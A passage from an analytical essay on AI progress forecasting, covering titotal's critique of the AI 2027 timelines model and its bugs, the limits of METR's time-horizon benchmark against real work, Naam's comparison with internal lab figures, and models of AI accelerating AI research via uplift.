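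The remaining claim was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. But titotal was sceptical, especially about language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

The authors defended the curve at length in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in late 2025. They admitted that their original reasoning had been underdeveloped, but now thought that superexponential growth deserved more than 45%. They gave two reasons:

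- An AI that is much more capable than people at everything would beat them at tasks of every length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.
- Very long projects mostly require planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An agent that can do this for a thousand years needs little that is new to do it for two thousand. Going from one minute to two depends more on specialised knowledge, which carries over less well from one task to another.

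The argument from infinity depends on how one defines the horizon. Even excellent agents might succeed less often as tasks get longer, and their success rate could then fall below a fixed threshold such as 80%. Lifland and Jurkovic had made this point themselves in a footnote to the original forecast. The authors replied that an AI far better than people would probably stay above 80% at any length, but did not rule out a finite limit.

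Even if both arguments are right, they don't establish when the curve bends or how sharply. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months, but in the April model it began at 15 minutes. When he estimated the difficulty of each doubling without looking at the implications for the curve, he found the chosen formula too aggressive at short horizons. His May 2025 update let superexponential growth begin at different points, with a 25% chance that it began immediately. This fits the reasoning better, but titotal complained that about 90% of runs would now eventually become superexponential and that the change still had no data behind it.

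The far end of the curve is also hard to believe. With the model's medians, the horizon goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company can't increase its computing power or staff much in that time, and AI's help with research can't explain the jump, because the model adds that separately. The curve arguably only has to work up to the threshold, but Lifland's threshold was ten years and could be as long as 1,200, so some of his runs did depend on this stretch.

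### The nanosecond test

The horizon becomes infinite at time D/d, regardless of where it starts. The Reddit user mambo-12345 tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Titotal saw this as a sign that something was badly wrong with the curve.

The AI 2027 team answered that anyone who shortens the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the agents already are. This is correct. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If we extend the same curve back to that point, the doubling time there is about 16 years, and the horizon takes more than 160 years to become infinite. The test therefore used a combination of inputs that the theory rules out.

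The reply does not fix the underlying problem that the date on this curve depends mainly on D and d. Forecasters could roughly estimate D from METR's data, but they set d at 10% because that seemed about right, and the April model gave it no uncertainty. Lifland added some in May, and his median moved by only a month, but a wider range for d does not help much if its centre is a guess.

### Fitting the past

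titotal fitted the same superexponential formula to METR's points instead of choosing its inputs by judgement. The best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and a d of 8.4%. Another curve with three adjustable numbers fitted the points about equally well. The first curve reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the second reaches a horizon of a few months. METR had published only 11 points, far too few to choose between the two curves.

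Six curves that titotal drew through or near the data reach the two forecasters' thresholds at very different times:

| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve, with AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
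| A gentler acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The authors liked this exercise and said it would have fit on their blog. I think it is the strongest part of the critique because it does not depend on any mistake in the code. The choice of curve changed the forecast by years, and there was not enough data to determine which curve to use.

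Another 20 months of data have not settled whether growth is exponential or superexponential. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of about an hour on TH1.1, and the best models had reached about 40 hours by November 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in roughly 21 months. Without AI's help, the model's exponential curve would have taken 24 months and its superexponential curve 19. The actual time is between the two, and a factor-of-two error in the latest horizon would be enough to move the result to either side.

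### The error in the speed-up formula

The most consequential error was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. The model measures progress relative to 2024, so it can also be run backwards. When titotal did this with Jurkovic's inputs, the model put AI progress in early 2025 at about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. Further back, the formula gave multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI had slowed research down.

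The authors traced this to a bug. They had meant the speed-up itself, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow exponentially, and the code instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. The formula should have been

m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x

Both versions multiply algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the published code multiplies it by about 3, while the intended formula gives 1.87. The error therefore made much of the speedup from AI arrive too early.

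Repeating the single run with Lifland's medians moves the date from December 2026 to May 2027 on the superexponential curve and from July 2028 to May 2029 on the exponential curve. In the full simulation, the authors found that the correction delayed the median by about nine months.

The correction also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The forecasters admitted that the better fit was luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. They also thought critics should not demand that the model match a single noisy trend too closely. That is fair, but running the model backwards would have exposed the bug with very little work.

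### Faults in the benchmark method and the graph

The benchmarks-and-gaps method had a different problem. Its code never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which the write-up described in detail. Instead, the simulation drew the date of RE-Bench saturation from the forecasters' own ranges, and Jurkovic's most likely date was well before the one the curve gave. titotal at first said that the write-up had not disclosed those ranges, but withdrew this after finding them in a table. The authors clarified the text, but maintained that adjusting a fitted curve by judgement is reasonable.

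The forecasters and titotal also disagreed about the ceiling of 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve flattened near the current score, so AI would never have saturated the benchmark. The forecasters have the better case here. About a tenth of human attempts had already scored above 1.2, so a fitted ceiling near 0.6 made no sense, and assuming a higher one was better than trusting a fit to a handful of points.

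The forecasters conceded more about how the model's parts fitted together. The doubling time at saturation was about three months even in runs where growth was supposed to be exponential, so growth in those runs had sped up without justification. They agreed that this was not ideal and dropped RE-Bench from their next model. Lifland later found a mistake in his own estimate of the gap for speed and number of copies. With correct reasoning, his estimate would have been about 8 or 22 months, depending on the data source, instead of 6.9.

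The graph that many people saw did not come from the timelines model. It appeared on the scenario's website, and Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it as evidence for the forecast when new results came out. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the timelines model used 10%. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest AI models in METR's data, whose points would have made the fit look worse.

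The forecasters apologised and said they had drawn a simplified curve because they were short of time. They later found a bug in the graph's code that made the curve rise faster during 2025 than it does in typical runs of the model. They argued that they had therefore understated their case, since new results would have fit the model's real path even better. That is true, but anyone who judged the forecast by how well data points fit the graph was testing a curve that no version of the model had produced. The faults in the graph did not affect the model's dates.

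When first posted, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* also had a wording problem. It described about half of the runs simply as "exponential", but those runs too grew faster than exponentially once the model added AI's help. The forecast now includes a qualification.

### How far the corrections moved the dates

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, largely in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, added 13 months to the time-horizon method's forecast. Letting superexponential growth start later added another five months. Together, the May changes moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the speed-up bug moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500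 each.

The authors called corrections of this size normal in a young field and disagreed that the model had been "bad". Their published median did not hold up, but a 30% chance within three years is still large enough to support their claim that 2027 was a serious possibility. A shift of more than two years is large for a forecast whose original median was only 28 months away. But it is small compared with the model's 80% range of 2025 to 2039, so readers who had taken that range seriously had less reason to change their minds.

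### Modelling against intuition

titotal's criticism went beyond particular errors. A physicist would want a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good match with data before anyone based decisions on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. Extra parameters added to the problem, because with so few data points a modeller can unintentionally get almost any answer. Some readers had nevertheless made life decisions because of AI 2027. titotal advised them to prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong.

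The authors replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to pay a lot now for benefits spread over a whole career. Someone who enrolls without thinking about AI is in effect assuming that it won't transform legal work soon, and someone who avoids all expensive commitments is in effect assuming that it might. Even making a robust plan requires some idea of which futures are likely enough to prepare for. They think the realistic alternative to a weak model is "vibes", and that combining a model with intuition is better than using intuition alone.

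This exchange supports the authors in one respect. They had written down their assumptions and published the code, so a stranger could find an error that changed the forecast by nine months. If Lifland had only announced that he expected a superhuman coder in 2027, nobody could have found the equivalent mistake in his reasoning. The model also shows which disagreements matter. Without one, it would be hard to guess that an eighty-fold difference in the required horizon might change the forecast by only two months.

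However, the model was a worse source of dates than its author's judgement. Lifland's two methods gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028, while his all-things-considered median was 2030. After the corrections, the time-horizon method gave November 2029, close to his original estimate. He had allowed for factors missing from the model, not for bugs, so the agreement is partly luck. But it suggests that forecasters should adjust the output of any new model generously, especially when nobody outside the team has checked it.

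I would start with METR's plain exponential because it has fewer inputs to get wrong. But it assumes that AI's growing help with research will not change the pace of progress, which is a large assumption. A forecaster who wants to relax it has to add a formula for that help, and should then run the result backwards in time and try several curve shapes before quoting a median. Choosing a measure for which the shape of the curve matters less also helps. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected the speed-up that programmers get from AI to grow somewhat superexponentially too. They found this much less important than it is for time horizons, because they were far less uncertain about the level of speed-up an Automated Coder would require.

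## Checking benchmark results against real work

Suppose a manager asks an engineer to make a sign-up page less confusing. Before writing any code, the engineer has to find out who complained and what confused them, learn why a colleague built the page that way, and persuade the designers to accept a change. It may take weeks to see whether more people sign up, and no program can check whether the page is now clear.

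METR deliberately leaves most of this out of its tasks so that agents and people compete fairly and a program can score the results. In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the news site Transformer, Witkin quotes five differences from real work that METR listed in its original paper. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents to work with or compete against. They rarely limit resources, a single mistake seldom does much harm, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

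The lack of quick feedback in real work may hurt current agents the most. On RE-Bench, they checked their score far more often than human experts did. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reinforcement learning is also harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

If agents are worse at real work than METR's chart suggests but improve at it just as fast, every date in the forecast moves back by the same amount. If they also improve more slowly, the gap between test results and real work widens, and later milestones are delayed more than earlier ones.

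### When people judge the whole result

Automatic tests usually don't detect that code is unreadable or that it solves the wrong problem. METR found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole result than when it relies on an algorithm. In a separate METR study from 2026, maintainers (the people who decide which changes a software project accepts) rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests.

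If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, GPT-5's 50% horizon would disappear rather than just shorten. On METR's original curve, GPT-5 succeeds at 94% of five-minute tasks and 80% of 25-minute tasks. With half of that work rejected, these figures would fall to 47% and 40%, and even a perfect test score would only just reach 50%. Longer horizons on the tests would not close this gap unless the rejection rate also fell as models improved.

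Maintainers reject some human work too, so the fair standard for agents is the human acceptance rate, not 100%. A rejected change may also need only small repairs and still save an engineer time, though an Automated Coder would have to make those repairs without an engineer.

METR compared different fields and found that horizons grew exponentially from very different levels. This supports the milder claim that horizons are shorter but grow at a similar rate. A reader of Witkin's article recalled that some commentators, perhaps including the AI critic Gary Marcus, had expected the trend not to extend beyond software, and thought METR's comparison had probably proved them wrong. But measuring a horizon requires some way of scoring the results, so the comparison is weak evidence about work that is hard to grade.

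### Tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues included some work of that kind in their November 2026 tests. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

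Even so, the models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". METR's staff evidently wouldn't yet use a borderline design. Two ratings on a verbal scale also aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish.

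The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports similar complaints from OpenAI's researchers about their own agents. Those interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

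Weak judgement would delay some milestones more than others. An Automated Coder has to judge code well, but a Superhuman AI Researcher must also choose which experiments are worth running. A forecaster who accepts these results should therefore allow more time between the two milestones, but need not delay the first as much.

### Witkin's case against the METR graph

Witkin concluded that METR's chart "cannot be saved" and that forecasters should look for better information. His first argument is about realism. METR scored its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the tasks in the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

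That figure describes the models of early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger TH1.1 set "nearly saturated", which suggests that the best models now pass many more of the messy tasks. The lag of 7 to 15 months that Jurkovic found on the messier tasks matters, but it is only a delay. However, METR's messy tasks are still much tidier than redesigning a sign-up page.

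The second argument is that models may have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 task families in METR's set to HCAST's own list of risks. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Memorised answers would raise scores on some tasks and not others, making the results harder to interpret. The worry is reasonable, but Witkin doesn't show how much contamination affected the results. Comparing models' success on public and private tasks of the same length would test this directly.

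Most of the article is about the people whose times METR used as the human baseline. METR's staff recruited them mainly through their own professional networks, and Witkin estimates that each task had only about three successful attempts. METR also paid by the hour, so people earned more if they took longer. It paid a bonus for success, worth half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and another for the fastest person, worth the full rate times that average. Witkin thought most people had too little chance of winning the second bonus to hurry for it.

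The bonuses seem to weaken the incentive to work slowly for more hourly pay. Take a task that lasts four hours on average, at $100 an hour. Someone who succeeds in four hours earns $600, including a $200 bonus for success, and a fifth hour would add $100. But the fastest person gets an extra $400, and with about three people per task, each has roughly a one in three chance of being the fastest. Taking the fifth hour also lowers the pay per hour from $150 to $140, which matters to anyone with other work waiting.

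Witkin's criticism about missing context is better supported. When METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts, it found that people spent 25–75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's own engineers also solved some problems from its codebase 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. METR agrees that its human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. If they are 5 to 18 times too long, the horizons are 2.3 to 4.2 doublings too high for predicting when agents can replace such experts, which is 8 to 15 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

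### Whether the flaws reach the trend

Many readers replied to Witkin that errors in the human times change the task lengths on the chart but not the growth rate. METR had made the same point in its original paper, arguing that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead to agents doing tasks of days or weeks within a decade. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which would shift the forecast by about 23 months at the seven-month doubling time METR was using. METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it was published, so this earlier argument is the closest thing to a reply.

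Witkin objected that the errors might differ with task length. An expert can save little time on a very short task but might finish a long one in a fraction of the official time. Suppose experts take as long as contractors on one-minute tasks, but a tenth as long on eight-hour tasks. METR would count progress from one minute to eight hours as 8.9 doublings, but it would be only 5.6 doublings in expert time. A doubling time of 4.3 months would then become 6.9 months.

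This could therefore matter a great deal, but some of the errors would have the opposite effect. Time spent reading instructions also inflates the recorded times for short tasks, by up to a factor of four in METR's recordings, which would make true growth faster than the chart implies. True growth would also be faster if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

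Witkin also expected the uncertainty in the human times to be enormous, and METR's confidence intervals leave it out. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis mostly answers this concern for the trend, which hardly changed, but it is less reassuring about the horizons themselves.

Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways, according to the journalist Derek Thompson. Von Arx's conclusion is better than Witkin's. The flaws Witkin found are good reasons to distrust the hours on the vertical axis, but they don't explain why new models kept landing near a line drawn through older ones.

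### Naam's comparison with work inside the labs

Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work by comparing benchmark-based time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For models that METR had not measured, he estimated horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times Google's for the same models. The horizons projected in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times the internal figures at both companies.

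Naam also compared the internal figures with an estimate for the best model available on 1 September 2026. That model's estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The smaller ratios are more believable. A gap between two measurements of the same model can't be due to Anthropic being far ahead of the other two companies, as critics suggested it might be. The 26.7-hour estimate also looks too high compared with METR's later results. In November, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was 5.6 times its 80% horizon, and applying that ratio to the November figure would give an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. That is about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's ratio of 33.

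OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that the company's figures come from its researchers' everyday use of coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task, and OpenAI estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably makes the agents look more successful than they are, since vague requests are the hardest to judge.

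OpenAI published a second post under the same main title in November. The Rundown AI reports these success rates from it, for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can estimate time horizons from OpenAI's October figures by placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through them. This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12 minutes. METR's 50% horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times as long as the OpenAI estimate, and that ratio is roughly half the ratio at 80%.

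Google's own conclusions fit a modest internal horizon. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly.

### Differences between the two measurements

Naam's comparison may mix two kinds of hours. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need, while OpenAI's estimates may be for a researcher who already knows the code. If they are, and such researchers work 5 to 18 times faster, this difference alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. Witkin's earlier point would then largely explain the gap, but it would still matter to anyone forecasting when agents will replace those researchers.

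The two measurements also differ in how they count human help. An agent on a METR task has complete instructions and works alone, but a researcher may start with a rough request and clarify it later. If the researcher steps in, the task no longer counts as completed without help, even if the agent did nothing wrong. In a September post, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. It also announced in that post that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. Because the intern works under human direction, this is compatible with a 12-minute horizon for unsupervised work at 80% success.

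In an addendum, Naam addresses another objection, that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault whose cause lies in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was wrong. METR checks its tasks for such problems, but everyday requests aren't checked. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, including these impossible requests makes the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter. Naam's comparison uses the 80% horizon, so it is especially sensitive to impossible tasks.

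Averaging over very different kinds of work has a similar effect. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If a quarter of all requests were that hard, overall success could not exceed about 81%, even if agents never failed at anything else. The 80% horizon could then stay very short while agents took over most of the other work.

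The gap may still be real, but these points make 33 a poor estimate of how much worse agents are at real work in general. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, although Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what the difference means. Lewis adds that the useful success rate depends on the goal. For something like a scientific breakthrough, any chance of success would be transformative, so a horizon at 80% success could badly understate an agent's value.

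### A fixed delay or a widening gap

If Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI is right and stays the same, real work is about five doublings behind the benchmark (log₂ 33 is 5.04). That delays any forecast date by 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or by 35 months at seven months per doubling. Google's ratio of 41 adds only another month at the faster rate. So even a very large gap between tests and real work would move an early forecast by a year and a half to three years, provided real-work ability grows as fast as benchmark scores.

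A forecaster who has already raised the required horizon because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones should not also add all of this delay.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, he found, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. The Rundown AI's figures suggest that the answer depends heavily on the success rate. Fitting the same kind of curve to the March figures gives this comparison:

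| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In METR's trend since 2023, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The internal horizon grew slightly faster than that at a 35% success rate, slightly more slowly at 50%, and hardly at all at 80%. Naam's finding is therefore compatible with a fast-growing horizon if the agents have become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

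The last row is the least certain because each curve has only two points and none of the success rates is above 46%. Data on shorter tasks would give a much better estimate. The growth at lower success rates is easier to confirm. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months, whatever the shape of the curve.

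Even that comparison is between different sets of work. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would exaggerate the models' progress. They may also have started delegating harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of that progress. OpenAI's September post reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did.

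Growth may also be slower in some kinds of work for other reasons. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics, and if reinforcement learning drove it, work with slow or unclear feedback should have benefited less. Anthropic's figures are evidence against this. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as having led a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt, under supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings and can't be converted into a horizon.

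This second dispute matters much more than the first. The next table starts from Naam's 12 minutes in October 2026 and shows when agents would reach an 80% horizon of a working week or a working year on real tasks.

| Doubling time | Working week (40 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Early 2029 | Late 2030 |
| 5 months | End of 2029 | Spring 2032 |
| 7 months | Spring 2031 | Mid-2034 |
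| 19 months | 2038 | 2047 |

By comparison, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long and would reach a working year in spring 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months. Starting from the shorter horizon and growing at the same pace would delay that to late 2030. If growth continued at Naam's slower rate instead, it could take until the 2040s.

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic about coding. An agent that could complete a week's work from colleagues' vague requests 80% of the time would already be doing much of an engineer's job, and no company would need to wait until it could complete a year's work. But the choice of column matters less than the choice between the first and last rows, and seven months of data from one company are not enough to tell which row is closest.

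## Adding the speed-up from AI that helps to build AI

The forecasts with the earliest dates all rely on a feedback loop in which AI makes AI researchers more productive, they build better AI sooner, and the better AI helps them even more. This feedback can change a forecast date by years. In the April 2025 model behind AI 2027, a run with Lifland's median inputs and steady exponential growth needed 77 months of progress at the 2024 pace. With AI's help, that progress took about four years, even after the authors corrected the formula.

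METR's trend line already includes whatever help AI has given so far, because that help went into the models on the chart. The line doesn't include any further growth in that help. To add that growth, a forecaster needs to know how much AI speeds up progress now and how fast that speed-up is increasing.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. AI-driven acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, is much smaller. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much uplift a company would need to double its overall pace.

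Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers can't make chips arrive sooner. If training compute and algorithms have each contributed half of progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. Cotra estimated the required speed-up in algorithmic progress at 2.5 to 3 times, then widened the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

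Better algorithms come from experiments as well as from thinking, and experiments take time and computing power. Economists often combine two such inputs with the Cobb–Douglas formula:

research output = L^a × C^(1 − a)

Here L is labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. If a is one half, researchers who work four times as fast on the same computers produce only twice as much. To make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast, they would therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

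Ideas also become harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster uses up the easy ones sooner, so it needs more and more labour to keep up its new pace. Cotra thought the required uplift might be about 10 after several months of faster progress, though it could be much higher or lower.

Ryan Greenblatt's version of the formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, so doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of about 3.5. This figure looks more modest than Cotra's estimate mainly because it excludes the contribution of larger training runs and covers only research output. With Greenblatt's weight, making algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast requires an uplift of 5 to 7, which is within Cotra's range.

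An uplift of ten in this sense means each researcher does ten days of work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve far less, because they would have to divide up the work and wait for one another. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built these limits into the AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 timelines model in December 2025. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

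The model measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company that doubles its software efficiency can use the same chips to train an AI model that would previously have needed twice as many.

The model starts with coding. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones that AI can't yet do limit total coding output. Adding coders who work in parallel brings diminishing returns, and a hundred times as many coders provide only about ten times as much effective coding labour. The model then combines coding labour with computing power to calculate how fast the company can run experiments.

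Research taste determines how much the company learns from those experiments. The December version gave the median researcher a taste score of 1 and the best researcher in a thousand a score of about 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest. When it matches the best human researcher, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher.

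Taste multiplied by the rate of experiments gives research effort, R. Software efficiency, S, then grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate is R/S^β. Every time software efficiency doubles, the company needs 2^β times as much research effort to keep the same growth rate. If uplift jumped once and then stayed constant, progress would speed up at first and then slow towards its old rate as the remaining improvements got harder, so lasting acceleration requires uplift that keeps growing.

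Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on whether its taste improves faster than the problems get harder. If each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by 2^m and nothing else changes, it multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(m − β). When β is 1, ten doublings make progress four times as fast if m is 1.2, but only a quarter as fast if m is 0.8. Lifland's original settings gave a 38% chance that m would exceed β, in which case better taste alone would keep accelerating progress until it neared physical limits. Many of the other runs still reached superintelligence within a few years because computing power kept growing.

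The group said that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo trusted the model's forecast of when coding will be automated more than its forecast of what happens afterwards. The model also leaves out possible shortages of training data, which would delay progress, and the automation of chip design and production, which would speed it up.

### Extending the uplift trend

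In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a much simpler calculation that extrapolates coding uplift instead of time horizons. An AI that makes no difference has an uplift of 1, so they assume that uplift minus 1, the part AI adds, grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. Since log₂ 19 is 4.25, that takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and ends in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

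| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The requirement of 32 is the full model's median, and it adds less than four months. The starting uplift affects the date much more. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in a survey, while a METR experiment produced figures between 1.04 and 1.2. Changing the starting uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by more than two and a half years.

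The doubling time came from the same staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the latest answers, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo accepted that employees probably exaggerate, but argued that their bias would have to be growing quickly to explain much of the increase. He chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt suspected slower growth. Even if he is right about the bias, exaggeration raises the starting point, which makes the predicted date too early.

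### How much faster the staff are

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. METR ran one in the first half of 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the developers' error about their own speed is still a reason to distrust surveys.

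METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they came to regard its results, including the figures of 1.04 and 1.2, as unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who rely most on AI probably also gain the most from it, so the trial probably underestimated uplift. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it could not accurately time people who ran several agents at once.

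METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, November 2026) avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

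This compares Fable 5 with an older AI rather than with people working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. But the task has a single clear measure of success, the running time, which suits current agents unusually well. The same improvement in models might help much less with choosing a research question.

### Working backwards from eight times as much code

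Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original time-horizon paper, estimated what this implies for research as a whole. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

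That formula uses a fixed value for how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with different values of this elasticity of substitution, which is low when each kind of work is of little use without the other.

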